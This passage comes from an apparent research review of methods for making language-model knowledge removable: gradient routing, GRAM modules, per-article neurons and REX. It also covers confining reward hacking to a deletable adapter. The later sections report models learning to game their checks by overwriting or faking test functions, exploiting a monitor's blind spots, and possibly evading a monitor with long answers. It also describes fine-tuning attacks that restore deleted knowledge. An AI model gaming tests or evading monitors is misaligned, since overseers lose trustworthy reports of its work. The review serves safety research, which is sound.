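The first test used a model with 64 million parameters and children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers wanted to remove Spanish, so they made one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer removable. They moved varying shares of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled data. At every share they tested, the new method kept more English and removed more Spanish than the original version of gradient routing. It also removed more Spanish than filtering whenever any labels were missing, but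 its English was worse. With 1 percent of the labels missing, its final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's loss 80 percent of the way through training.

To measure how much the retained weights still learned, Shilov and colleagues define

leakage = (forget tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabeled forget tokens in training).

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabeled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. The leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the labels missing, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

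These figures may be too low. Deleting neurons can make a model give extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere by adjusting the output probabilities after training, but not when they measured leakage.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a second, more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They added no artificial labeling errors, but articles on other subjects also contain some biology. They compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

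The table gives each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95 percent means an ordinary model would need 95 percent less computation to reach the same loss. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry, environment (%) | Other topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
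| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on other topics because they had the same amount of training on a narrower set of articles. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept far more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. The masked model also had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model at any given loss on the retained subjects.

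A developer choosing among the finished models might still prefer the weak filter, because removing 99 percent of the biology knowledge instead of 95 percent raises the penalty on neighboring subjects from 7 to 38 percent. The choice depends largely on how dangerous the last few percent of the knowledge is. Results were similar when the researchers removed military topics instead.

### Whether absorption is the explanation

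Routing can outperform filtering for reasons other than the proposed one. To examine the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly new stories would change each group of weights in a finished bilingual model if no masks were applied. They divided the size of each group's gradient by the size of its weights to make groups of different sizes comparable.

Spanish stories mostly changed the removable weights, and English stories mostly changed the retained ones. The removable weights responded much more to Spanish than to English, as absorption predicts. But the retained weights responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, and one would expect a clearer difference if they had been learning hardly any Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Their measurements also came from a model trained with perfect labels,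 so they do not show what unlabeled Spanish does during training.

Later evidence is mixed. Roland and colleagues found the same advantage over filtering when half the labels were missing. After the removal, their routed model matched an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent of its training on the forbidden subjects, while the filtered model matched one that had completed 85 percent. They attribute this to absorption but say that nobody has directly confirmed the explanation. In exploratory experiments with toy tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov's team had reported, and they describe their own evidence for absorption as weak.

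A better measure would be whether an unlabeled example teaches the model something that survives the deletion. The formula for side effects from the first section can estimate this:

ΔL_cut ≈ −η (g · g_cut).

Here g is the retained weights' gradient on the unlabeled example, with the removable weights switched on. The other gradient, g_cut, shows how the same weights would have to change to improve the model's predictions of forget data after the removable weights are deleted. If absorption works, the product of g and g_cut should be much closer to zero with routing than with filtering, even if g is large.

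An intervention would be even more convincing. Researchers could train two models identically, except for switching off one model's removable weights whenever it processes unlabeled forget data. If that model's retained weights learned as much as they do with filtering, then the presence of the removable weights must be protecting the other model. DEMix comes close to this comparison but differs from gradient routing in too many other ways to settle the question.

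### How hard the knowledge is to recover

Someone with a copy of the weights could try to restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until each model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 50 steps with RMU, the unlearning baseline, and 350 with selective gradient masking. The strict filter also took 350 steps, and the weak one took 325.

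Full recovery took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training set. An attacker may not need a full recovery, however, and the loss fell faster at first than in the weakly filtered model. Shilov and colleagues think this faster initial drop means the method removed some of the biology only superficially.

Part of the routed model's resistance could also have come from its being worse in general. To check this, the researchers started from less-trained versions of the filtered models that matched the routed model on general topics. The routed model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. This supports the claim that the method removes knowledge about as thoroughly as filtering, but not the claim that it is more thorough. Neither method stops an attacker from putting the missing information in the prompt.

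### Missing labels and wrong labels

In the story experiments, researchers chose at random which examples would lack labels, so the unlabeled examples resembled the labeled ones. This is the best case for absorption. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous instructions in unusual slang. Ward and colleagues call these systematic blind spots. If the features learned from labeled text don't help predict the missed text, the error on that text stays large and the retained weights learn from it. The Wikipedia test is closer to this situation, because the biology in an article about medicine differs from that in an article about beetles.

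Wrong labels are a different problem from missing ones. Shilov and colleagues tested one kind by marking some English stories as Spanish. Their method still removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, except when the classifier caught every Spanish story, but it left the model with worse English than filtering did across most of the range tested.

They did not deliberately test the more dangerous labeling error, in which forget data is confidently labeled as retain data. The table of training rules suggests this would do more damage than a missing label. For data with a retain label, the removable weights are off during prediction, so they cannot reduce the prediction error. In the two-weight example, a virus question with a retain label would raise r from 0 to 0.5, no matter how much f had already learned.

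Developers can limit this risk by giving the retain label only to text they are sure about and leaving the rest unlabeled. In the Wikipedia experiment, only 10 percent of the non-biology articles had a retain label. The method worked even though those articles were a random sample and some probably contained biology.

### The cost of not sharing weights

Critics of gradient routing point out that researchers have proposed modular training many times, and that it never caught on because a network that shares all its weights usually performs better. In a post also titled *Gradient Routing*, the method's inventors call excessive cost the most likely way for the approach to fail. They also describe how much tuning it needed, including which tokens to route, how many neurons to set aside and how strong to make the masks.

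The original version of gradient routing made training much less efficient. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to Wikipedia, the finished model was only about as good as a model trained on weakly filtered data that had completed 20 percent of its training. Selective gradient masking reduced the penalty on general topics to about 5 percent, at least in a small model. Later experiments extended gradient routing to models with billions of parameters.

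Separation hurts performance more when the developer also wants to use the removable knowledge. Before the deletion, the Wikipedia model was meant to serve vetted biologists, but it was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85 percent. Articles labeled as biology had trained only one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer, and the rest of the model had not adapted to them.

Shilov and colleagues then set aside more neurons and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. This cut the penalty on biology to 30 percent before the deletion, and from 99 to 88 percent after it. The change made the full model much more useful to biologists but left more biology knowledge in the version for everyone else.

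## Pretraining a model with removable knowledge modules

If a developer could switch a model's knowledge of a subject on and off, a vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a version that knows advanced virology while everyone else used one that doesn't. Data filtering can produce such versions, but each one needs its own training run, which is too expensive for the largest models. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues described gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that produces all the versions from a single run. They did the work at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the Wikipedia model in the last section.

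### Core and auxiliary modules

Each layer of a transformer contains a large block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small auxiliary module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the block is the sum

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules. Each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. Switching off the virology module removes its term from the sum in every layer, and deleting its weights makes the change permanent. In a model with 800 million parameters, the core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each auxiliary module had 640.

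In GRAM, the label on the data determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which are on afterward. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no trained router.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the text, but the core and the other shared weights learn from it only with a certain probability, called the auxiliary spread. The core always learns from general text. During that training, the program also switches on and trains one randomly chosen auxiliary module with a second probability, called core robustness.

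A higher auxiliary spread should make the full model better at virology, because the large core can adapt to the subject, but it also leaves more virology knowledge in the core after the developer removes the module. If core robustness is zero, the auxiliary modules are never on during training on general text, and they may interfere with how the model handles such text when they are on later. If core robustness is one, some module is on for every batch of general text, and the core may come to depend on having a module on.

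### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. The compute ratio of any other model is then

(steps the ordinary model needs to reach the other model's loss) / (steps it needs to reach its own final loss).

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and its loss on virology text after s steps is 30 × s^(−0.2), so its final loss is 3.00. If a model without the virology module has a loss of 3.45 on the same text, it matches the ordinary model after (30/3.45)⁵ steps, or about 50,000. The compute ratio is therefore 0.50, although the loss is only 15 percent higher than the ordinary model's final loss.

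This score is one minus the compute penalty in the Wikipedia experiment. An ideal model would score at least 1 on everything its user is allowed to access and 0 on everything else. In practice, a model can't score 0 because a virology paper is mostly ordinary English and general science, which the core learns from other text. So it is more useful to compare the model with one trained on filtered data.

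### Removing topics from children's stories

In the first test, the researchers trained a 26-million-parameter model on 2 million children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules: deadlines, aliens, past eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, the researchers trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. They also tested adapters, described below, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model toward random guesses on unwanted text.

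| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was within 0.02 of filtering on every measure. Its ratio on removed topics was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a model that had never seen those topics. Even a model without that training scores this high because all the stories use similar language. Adapters scored low on removed topics partly because the model was weaker overall, as they also did worst on general stories.

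In one example, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The researchers also varied the two probabilities, auxiliary spread and core robustness. Increasing the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 raised the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on kept topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed ones, so some separation remained even when the core learned from every story. With core robustness at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all auxiliary modules off but only 0.87 with one on. Values between 0.4 and 0.8 brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, the score with the modules off fell to 0.79, as one would expect if the core relied on them.

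GRAM also worked with more topics. As the number of modules grew from 4 to 20, the ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on kept topics. On removed topics, it rose modestly but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. The total amount of data for the special topics was fixed, so each module had less to learn from as modules were added.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

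The more realistic test used the model with 800 million parameters, which trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp represented a specialized or private body of code. The general data included papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that a module could not benefit just from learning what a scientific paper looks like.

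GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and it used a fifth of the training compute. With the virology module on, the ratio for that subject was about 0.98. When the researchers multiplied the module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on virology rose smoothly with that number, while performance on general text stayed the same.

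Removing a module mostly raised the loss on specialist vocabulary. In a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, for example, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed on grammatical words. The researchers hand-picked their example sentences as illustrations, so these examples are weaker evidence than the averages.

Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover the removed knowledge by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, repeating the same text up to 200 times. The GRAM model resisted about as well as the filtered model, while the MaxEnt model regained most of what it had lost. They describe this attack as limited and expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

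All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts virology papers poorly should be less useful to someone planning an attack, but the experiments did not test whether the model could answer questions or plan laboratory work. Average loss could rise slightly even if the core retains a few important facts.

### How adapters compare

A developer can get much the same result with adapters. They train a model on general data only, freeze it, and then train a separate adapter for each sensitive subject on text about that subject mixed with general text. Deleting an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that subject. In the test with an 800-million-parameter model, these adapters matched GRAM on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and resisted fine-tuning about as well.

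An earlier version of the paper called the method GR-MoE, and its abstract said the method preserved capabilities better than adapters. The July version reports no such advantage in the main test. It also includes a control with 100-million-parameter models, in which the researchers swapped the two kinds of module. GRAM with adapters as its modules behaved like ordinary GRAM, and fine-tuning with small MLP modules behaved like fine-tuning with adapters. The remaining differences between the methods therefore come from how they train the modules, not from the modules' architecture.

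Four modules let a user choose among 2⁴ = 16 combinations of subjects, which would take 16 training runs with filtering. With all four GRAM modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas turning on all four adapters lowered performance in every subject and on general text. GRAM had never trained with all four modules on in this experiment, and Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation for its advantage.

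The other difference appears when labels are missing. The half-labeled test from the last section used models with 400 million parameters. For unlabeled text, GRAM switched on every module and trained them all. Adapters did no better than filtering. Their ratio on removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

This result is consistent with absorption, but the researchers had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size to get good performance. They also removed all four modules together, so the scores do not show whether the unlabeled virology text ended up in the virology module or in all four. This matters for access control because a laboratory permitted to use only the nuclear module might also receive some virology knowledge. The test also did not cover systematic gaps in the labels.

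A developer with complete labels and only one sensitive subject per user therefore has little reason to choose GRAM over adapters. But the main test may have favored adapters, because each subject had little data and the model trained on it only once. With much more data, an adapter may be too small to hold what a model could learn.

### Larger models and the cost of relearning

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and increased the training data in proportion. The four sensitive subjects always had about 1 percent as much data as the general text. In these runs, the researchers kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

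GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models improve on a specialist subject mostly by learning general language, which they can also learn from other text. Larger models have already learned the language, so more of their improvement depends on facts found only in the specialist data.

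The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A large model without its nuclear physics module could therefore perform better on that subject than a small model trained on it.

Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the attack used half a million tokens for every model. That was about 22 percent of the training data on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2 percent for the largest. At least part of the improvement must come from this difference.

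In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much data a model needs to regain a skill after filtering. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data with only 3 percent of the usual amount of Rust code. It scored 52 percent on the Rust test, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. When they restored the missing code, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1 percent of the Rust data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

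Relearning also took less data as models improved. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for the capitals of countries and restored it at different points in training. Over the last three points they tested, the data needed to learn the capitals, as a share of what a new model would need, fell from 15 to 1.8 percent in one run and from 22 to 1.1 percent in the other.

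So a better model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still be easier to teach. Marosi and Antal did not test removable modules, but a GRAM model that closely resembles a filtered one probably has the same weakness, which matters most for models with published weights.

The evidence at the largest sizes is also thin, with one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined data. Each update to the weights used one kind of text in the smaller runs, but mixed several kinds in the largest run while still sending each gradient to the right module. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, this change raised GRAM's ratio on the kept subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects at about 0.7. GRAM's performance can therefore depend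 heavily on details of the training program. Roland and colleagues expect GRAM to add complexity that developers might prefer to avoid, and as of July 2026 Anthropic had not applied it to its production models.

### A removable part for every article

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which limits how finely a developer can divide knowledge. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model in which each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles has its own removable part.

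Each layer had 500 shared neurons, which were on for every article, and a pool of 8,000 others. The program used the article's title to choose 100 neurons from the pool in a random but repeatable way. Two articles therefore had 1.25 pool neurons in common on average (100 × 100/8,000).

Unlike GRAM, this method lets all data train the shared neurons. When a fact appears in only one article, the shared neurons begin to learn it, but updates from millions of other articles interfere. The article's own neurons receive much less interference, so they learn the fact first, and little error remains to train the shared neurons. The shared neurons do learn facts that appear in many articles.

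To test this, Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article in their place. The model lost facts found only in the target article about as thoroughly as if it had been retrained without that article, but it kept facts that other articles also contained. Two unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. The new model also matched an ordinary one on four general tests.

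In a second experiment, the researchers treated all seven Harry Potter books as one source. They switched off that source's neurons, then fine-tuned the model on part of the books. It regained the ability to predict the rest no faster than a model that had never been trained on the books learned to do so. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed ordinary unlearning within ten training steps.

The method works well for removing one publisher's article or one person's data. Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove, because a technique described in many papers would end up in the shared neurons. A developer could prevent this by treating all those papers as one source, but would then need to identify them before training, as with GRAM.

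Permanent deletion is also difficult when articles share so many neurons. Deleting the neurons of 80 random articles would remove about 63 percent of the pool, since 1 − (1 − 1/80)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.63. A company that runs the model itself can just switch neurons off, but one that publishes the weights would have to delete them or trust users not to switch them back on.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

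GRAM has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't help a developer with a finished model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts after pretraining. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models:

1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and add copies of eight of them to each layer.
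2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Remove the new experts, then use the unlearning method RMU to clean up what remains.

The researchers tested REX on three open models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The original Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 83.2 percent on biology. Removing the new experts lowered the score only to 62.9, because the old parts of the model still held much of the knowledge. The unlearning step then lowered it to 32.4. Putting the experts back afterward raised it to 80.8, so they did contain most of what the model needed to answer the questions.

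Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without any life-science material.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| Unlearning alone | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| REX, with the experts removed before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| REX, with the experts attached during fine-tuning and removed afterward | 32.4 | 42.8 |

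The last row is the researchers' main result. They argue that the attached experts absorb most of what fine-tuning teaches about the hazardous subject, so removing the experts also removes that knowledge. This is useful for a developer who does all the fine-tuning before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so their case is closer to the third row, where harmless fine-tuning brought back much of the score. REX still did better than unlearning alone in both cases.

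REX also lowered the score on a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82.4 percent in the original Qwen3.5 to 77.2 percent in the version without the experts. Across the three models, biology and health questions accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop, which suggests that much of the loss was in legitimate knowledge close to the target.

GRAM's models learned only to predict text, and nobody knows whether training them to follow instructions would keep their modules separate. The REX fine-tuning results suggest that leaving the modules attached during this training helps, but REX uses a router, and its fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning.

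### Knowledge that overlaps

Roland and colleagues warn that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them. Marosi and Antal's chess experiment shows how much a model can learn about a subject from other data. They trained models only on games in which neither king was ever in check, then showed them the first check in new games. Among the legal replies, the models' top choice matched the player's move in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained with checks. The filtered models were much worse at telling which replies were legal. Filtering had removed a specific rule, but the models still learned most of their judgment about good moves from the rest of the game.

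Image generators have a similar problem, because a picture of a gun also contains useful information about light, metal and sand. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the unsafe content from the useful information by dividing each image's caption. They would split "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" into "An assault rifle", which goes to a removable unsafe branch, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to a shared branch.

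In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and only the unsafe digits appeared in thick strokes. After they removed the unsafe branch, the model could, as intended, draw thick versions of 0 to 4, though it had never seen any, and it did not draw 5 to 9.

They then compared their design with one inspired by GRAM, which used an extra module for unsafe images but left the captions whole. Both models learned from photographs in 1,000 categories, and the 131 categories of dogs and related animals counted as safe. Scores were higher when a model performed well on safe categories and poorly on unsafe ones. The design with divided captions scored 0.95 for producing the right category, compared with 0.91 for the GRAM-like design. It also scored 0.57 for how closely its images resembled real photographs, compared with 0.50.

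Rajan and colleagues conclude that unsafe knowledge separates poorly unless training explicitly controls what each part receives. Their figures support a milder version of that conclusion. When prompts named an unsafe category, the GRAM-like model produced it 1 percent of the time, the model with divided captions 0 percent, and an ordinary model 56 percent. Much of the difference in the first score came from safe images, where the GRAM-like model produced the right category 85 percent of the time and the model with divided captions 91 percent.

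Divided captions also worked on a larger collection of web images with 11 restricted categories. An ordinary model produced restricted content for 29.1 percent of the prompts that asked for it, a filtered model for 0.1 percent, and the model trained with divided captions for 1.6 percent. On a test of how well images matched harmless prompts, the three models scored 84.2, 79.3 and 82.3, respectively. The method recovered more than half of the quality lost to filtering but produced restricted content slightly more often than the filtered model.

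Applying this idea to text would require dividing each document into a part the core may learn from and a part only the module may learn from. That could work for a paper that combines general laboratory methods with the details of one dangerous virus, but not for a sentence that is equally useful to a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

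## Confining reward hacking to a removable adapter

The last two sections were about removing knowledge, which a developer can usually recognize by its topic. A disposition such as reward hacking has no topic, and a program that fakes its own test contains much the same code as a legitimate one, so a list of keywords cannot pick out the data to route.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own scored answers, so nobody can label them in advance, and each update changes what the model writes next. Someone has to recognize the bad answers, and developers often leave this to a monitor, a program or second model that flags suspicious ones. If the monitor always misses one kind of cheating, the model may learn to cheat that way.

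### Two goals in a grid world

Cloud and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024, using a tiny network that controlled an agent on a five-by-five grid. Each episode began with a diamond and a ghost in random positions and ended when the agent reached either one or after 32 moves. The researchers wanted the agent to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost.

The training program could tell which of the two the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight, which happened at random with a set probability. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there.

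The network had two experts, one for each goal, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a square under oversight, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to select that expert. Other episodes trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the diamond expert.

This agent outperformed the alternatives even with 1 percent oversight. With 5 percent, it did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much oversight. One alternative rewarded the agent for reaching either goal and penalized it only for reaching a ghost under oversight. Its agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and seek out nearby ghosts elsewhere. The other alternative discarded every episode that ended without oversight, and its agent failed to learn.

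Researchers who later reran the experiment found that, at 1 percent oversight, a simpler method did only slightly worse than routing. They held back some of the episodes with oversight and stopped ordinary training when performance on those episodes peaked, before the agent had fully learned to exploit the gaps in oversight. The grid world experiment still shows that training can put two goals in separate parts of a network, but it is weak evidence that routing is the best way to get good behavior from few labels.

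### The argument against penalizing what a monitor catches

*Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda from two of gradient routing's inventors, proposed applying the method to language models. A developer would let a model learn to reward hack, confine the hacking to one part of the network, and then ablate that part.

The agenda compares the developer to a teacher who can detect only some cheating. If the teacher punishes cheaters during the midterms, students have a reason to cheat in ways the teacher can't see. They don't have that reason during the midterms if the teacher waits until the final exam to introduce measures against cheating.

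A penalty on flagged answers can have the same effect. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose a model writes eight answers, all hacks that would score 1, and the monitor catches seven. If a penalty reduces those seven scores to 0, the average falls to 0.125 and training strongly reinforces the undetected hack. With routing, the monitor only determines which weights each answer can update. All eight answers still score 1, so training doesn't favor the undetected hack.

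The agenda acknowledges that routing gives a developer less control over behavior than penalties do. Its argument also depends on the model being able to reach undetectable cheating through small steps that each earn more reward, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### A test that the model can overwrite

*Steering RL Training* (2025) describes a coding environment in which a small model learns to cheat without being told to. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that run_tests() would check its solution, but not that it could replace that function by defining its own with the same name.

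Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked on 79 percent of the evaluation problems, meaning its solution passed its own test but not the real ones. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test anyway. Some of the fake tests printed results without checking them, and others contained wrong answers that matched the model's solution.

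The researchers compared two remedies that rely on a monitor. A penalty lowers a flagged answer's score by the amount a correct solution would earn. Screening leaves flagged answers out of the update. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking near zero and screening kept it to 0.9 percent. The slightly higher rate with screening is perhaps because correct answers that also replaced the test stayed in the training data. The models trained with these remedies also both solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

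Imperfect monitors often worked too. One monitor, a simple classifier of the model's internal activity, was right about 80 percent of the time during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in every run. With a monitor made artificially wrong 10 percent of the time, one run learned to hack, which brought the average hacking rate to 15 percent. Less accurate monitors also reduced coding performance because they penalized or discarded honest answers. Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection, and its results varied widely between runs.

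Some models showed signs of learning to evade the monitor. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model's answers became unusually long, and the monitor, itself a language model, was worse at judging long answers. Too few runs ended in hacking to establish evasion. Penalties are therefore a serious alternative to routing, at least when the monitor has no consistent blind spot.

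### Routing flagged hacks into an adapter

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues tested routing with a monitor that did have a consistent blind spot. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equaled a target. It returned both a solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat in three main ways:

- replace the test with one that always passed
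- delete the check that the solution used each number exactly once
- change the problem to an easier one

The monitor caught every hack of the first kind and none of the others.

The researchers froze the original model and added two adapters, one of them removable, each with 64 neurons per layer. Both adapters were on while the model wrote its answers. Unflagged answers updated both adapters, and flagged answers updated only the removable one. The researchers doubled the gradient for flagged answers to compensate for updating only one adapter. Otherwise, the model would have learned detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would have acted as a weak penalty. They also trained the model on LeetCode problems without a loophole while the removable adapter was off.

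After the removable adapter was deleted, the model hacked in 1.6 percent of its answers, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. It solved 79 percent of the puzzles in a version without loopholes, up from 60 percent. Leaving out the LeetCode training made no significant difference.

Penalties eliminated the fake tests, but the model learned to delete the number check instead and did so in about 26 percent of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. Ward and colleagues also trained the two adapters without routing. Deleting one of them left a hacking rate of about 22 percent, so removing an adapter was not enough by itself to stop the hacking.

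Before the deletion, the routed model used fake tests in up to 38 percent of its answers, but the two kinds of hack that the monitor couldn't detect never spread. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model had little to gain from them because fake tests already earned full reward, as in the example with eight answers. If so, the result depends on the monitor catching a hack that the model learns early and uses often. In a smaller experiment with addition problems, they swapped which hacks the monitor could detect, and the final model hacked about 60 percent of the time.

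The advantage also depended on how many puzzles had a loophole. When only half of them did, inoculation prompting worked as well as routing.

### Whether the adapter holds a general tendency

If the removable adapter contained a general tendency to cheat, it should also cause cheating on other tasks. Ward and colleagues tested this with LeetCode problems in a format similar to the puzzles. With both adapters on, the model hacked in about 40 percent of its answers, mostly by writing the expected results directly into its code, a hack that did not appear in training. Without the removable adapter, the rate fell to 10 percent, close to the starting model's 11.5 percent.

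The researchers then tried five prompts that differed more from the training format, and the extra hacking appeared with only one. With the other four, removing the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, so the adapter seems to have held some useful skills as well.

The researchers also trained a small model with 135 million parameters on six simple tasks. In one, it answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and could earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", and when trained with penalties, the model learned to use that word consistently. Across the six tasks, routing reduced hacking more than any other method tested, including in some tasks where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. The early spread of detected hacks cannot explain those cases. However, these experiments also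 used some penalties when training the model with its adapter off, so they do not test routing alone.

In the largest experiment, Qwen3-32B learned from recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labeled a fifth of those. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to exploit the scoring. The routed model never hacked, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30 percent of the tasks. A model trained with the same adapters but without routing hacked on about 80 percent.

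Without the prompt, the results were less clear. Most methods hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of the tasks, including the adapters without routing, which also solved more tasks correctly than the adapters with routing. Each result came from a single training run.

Ward and colleagues point out that a model that never hacks, even when instructed to, is not always desirable. The experiment did not test whether the routed model could still recognize an exploit, so it is unclear whether routing removed only the tendency to hack or also some of the ability.

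A related method first trains the removable adapter only on examples of the unwanted behavior, then freezes it while a second adapter learns from the remaining data. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that this suppresses unwanted traits more strongly than an instruction does, including traits that are hard to bring out with a prompt. The basic version preserves the wanted trait less well than some other methods. Routing outperformed it in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, which suggests that it helps to let the removable adapter keep learning alongside the other one.

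### An attempt to do without labels

All of these methods need examples of hacking that someone or something has recognized. In 2026, an independent researcher tried to avoid this in the coding environment where Qwen3-4B overwrites its test. The researcher took about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions, recorded the model's internal activity on each, and averaged the differences. This gave a steering direction meant to point from honesty toward cheating. The researcher would use it to choose which answers to route, so no one had to label answers during training.

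The final model never hacked in the evaluation, while a model trained without routing hacked 32 percent of the time. But a control direction, which the researcher built from text about vampires and text about werewolves, also reduced hacking to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 9 percent.

This happened because the researcher, to save time, had added four ready-made hacks to each batch for the first 30 steps but no ready-made honest solutions. A direction could therefore separate hacks from honest solutions by distinguishing outside text from the model's own writing, without detecting cheating.

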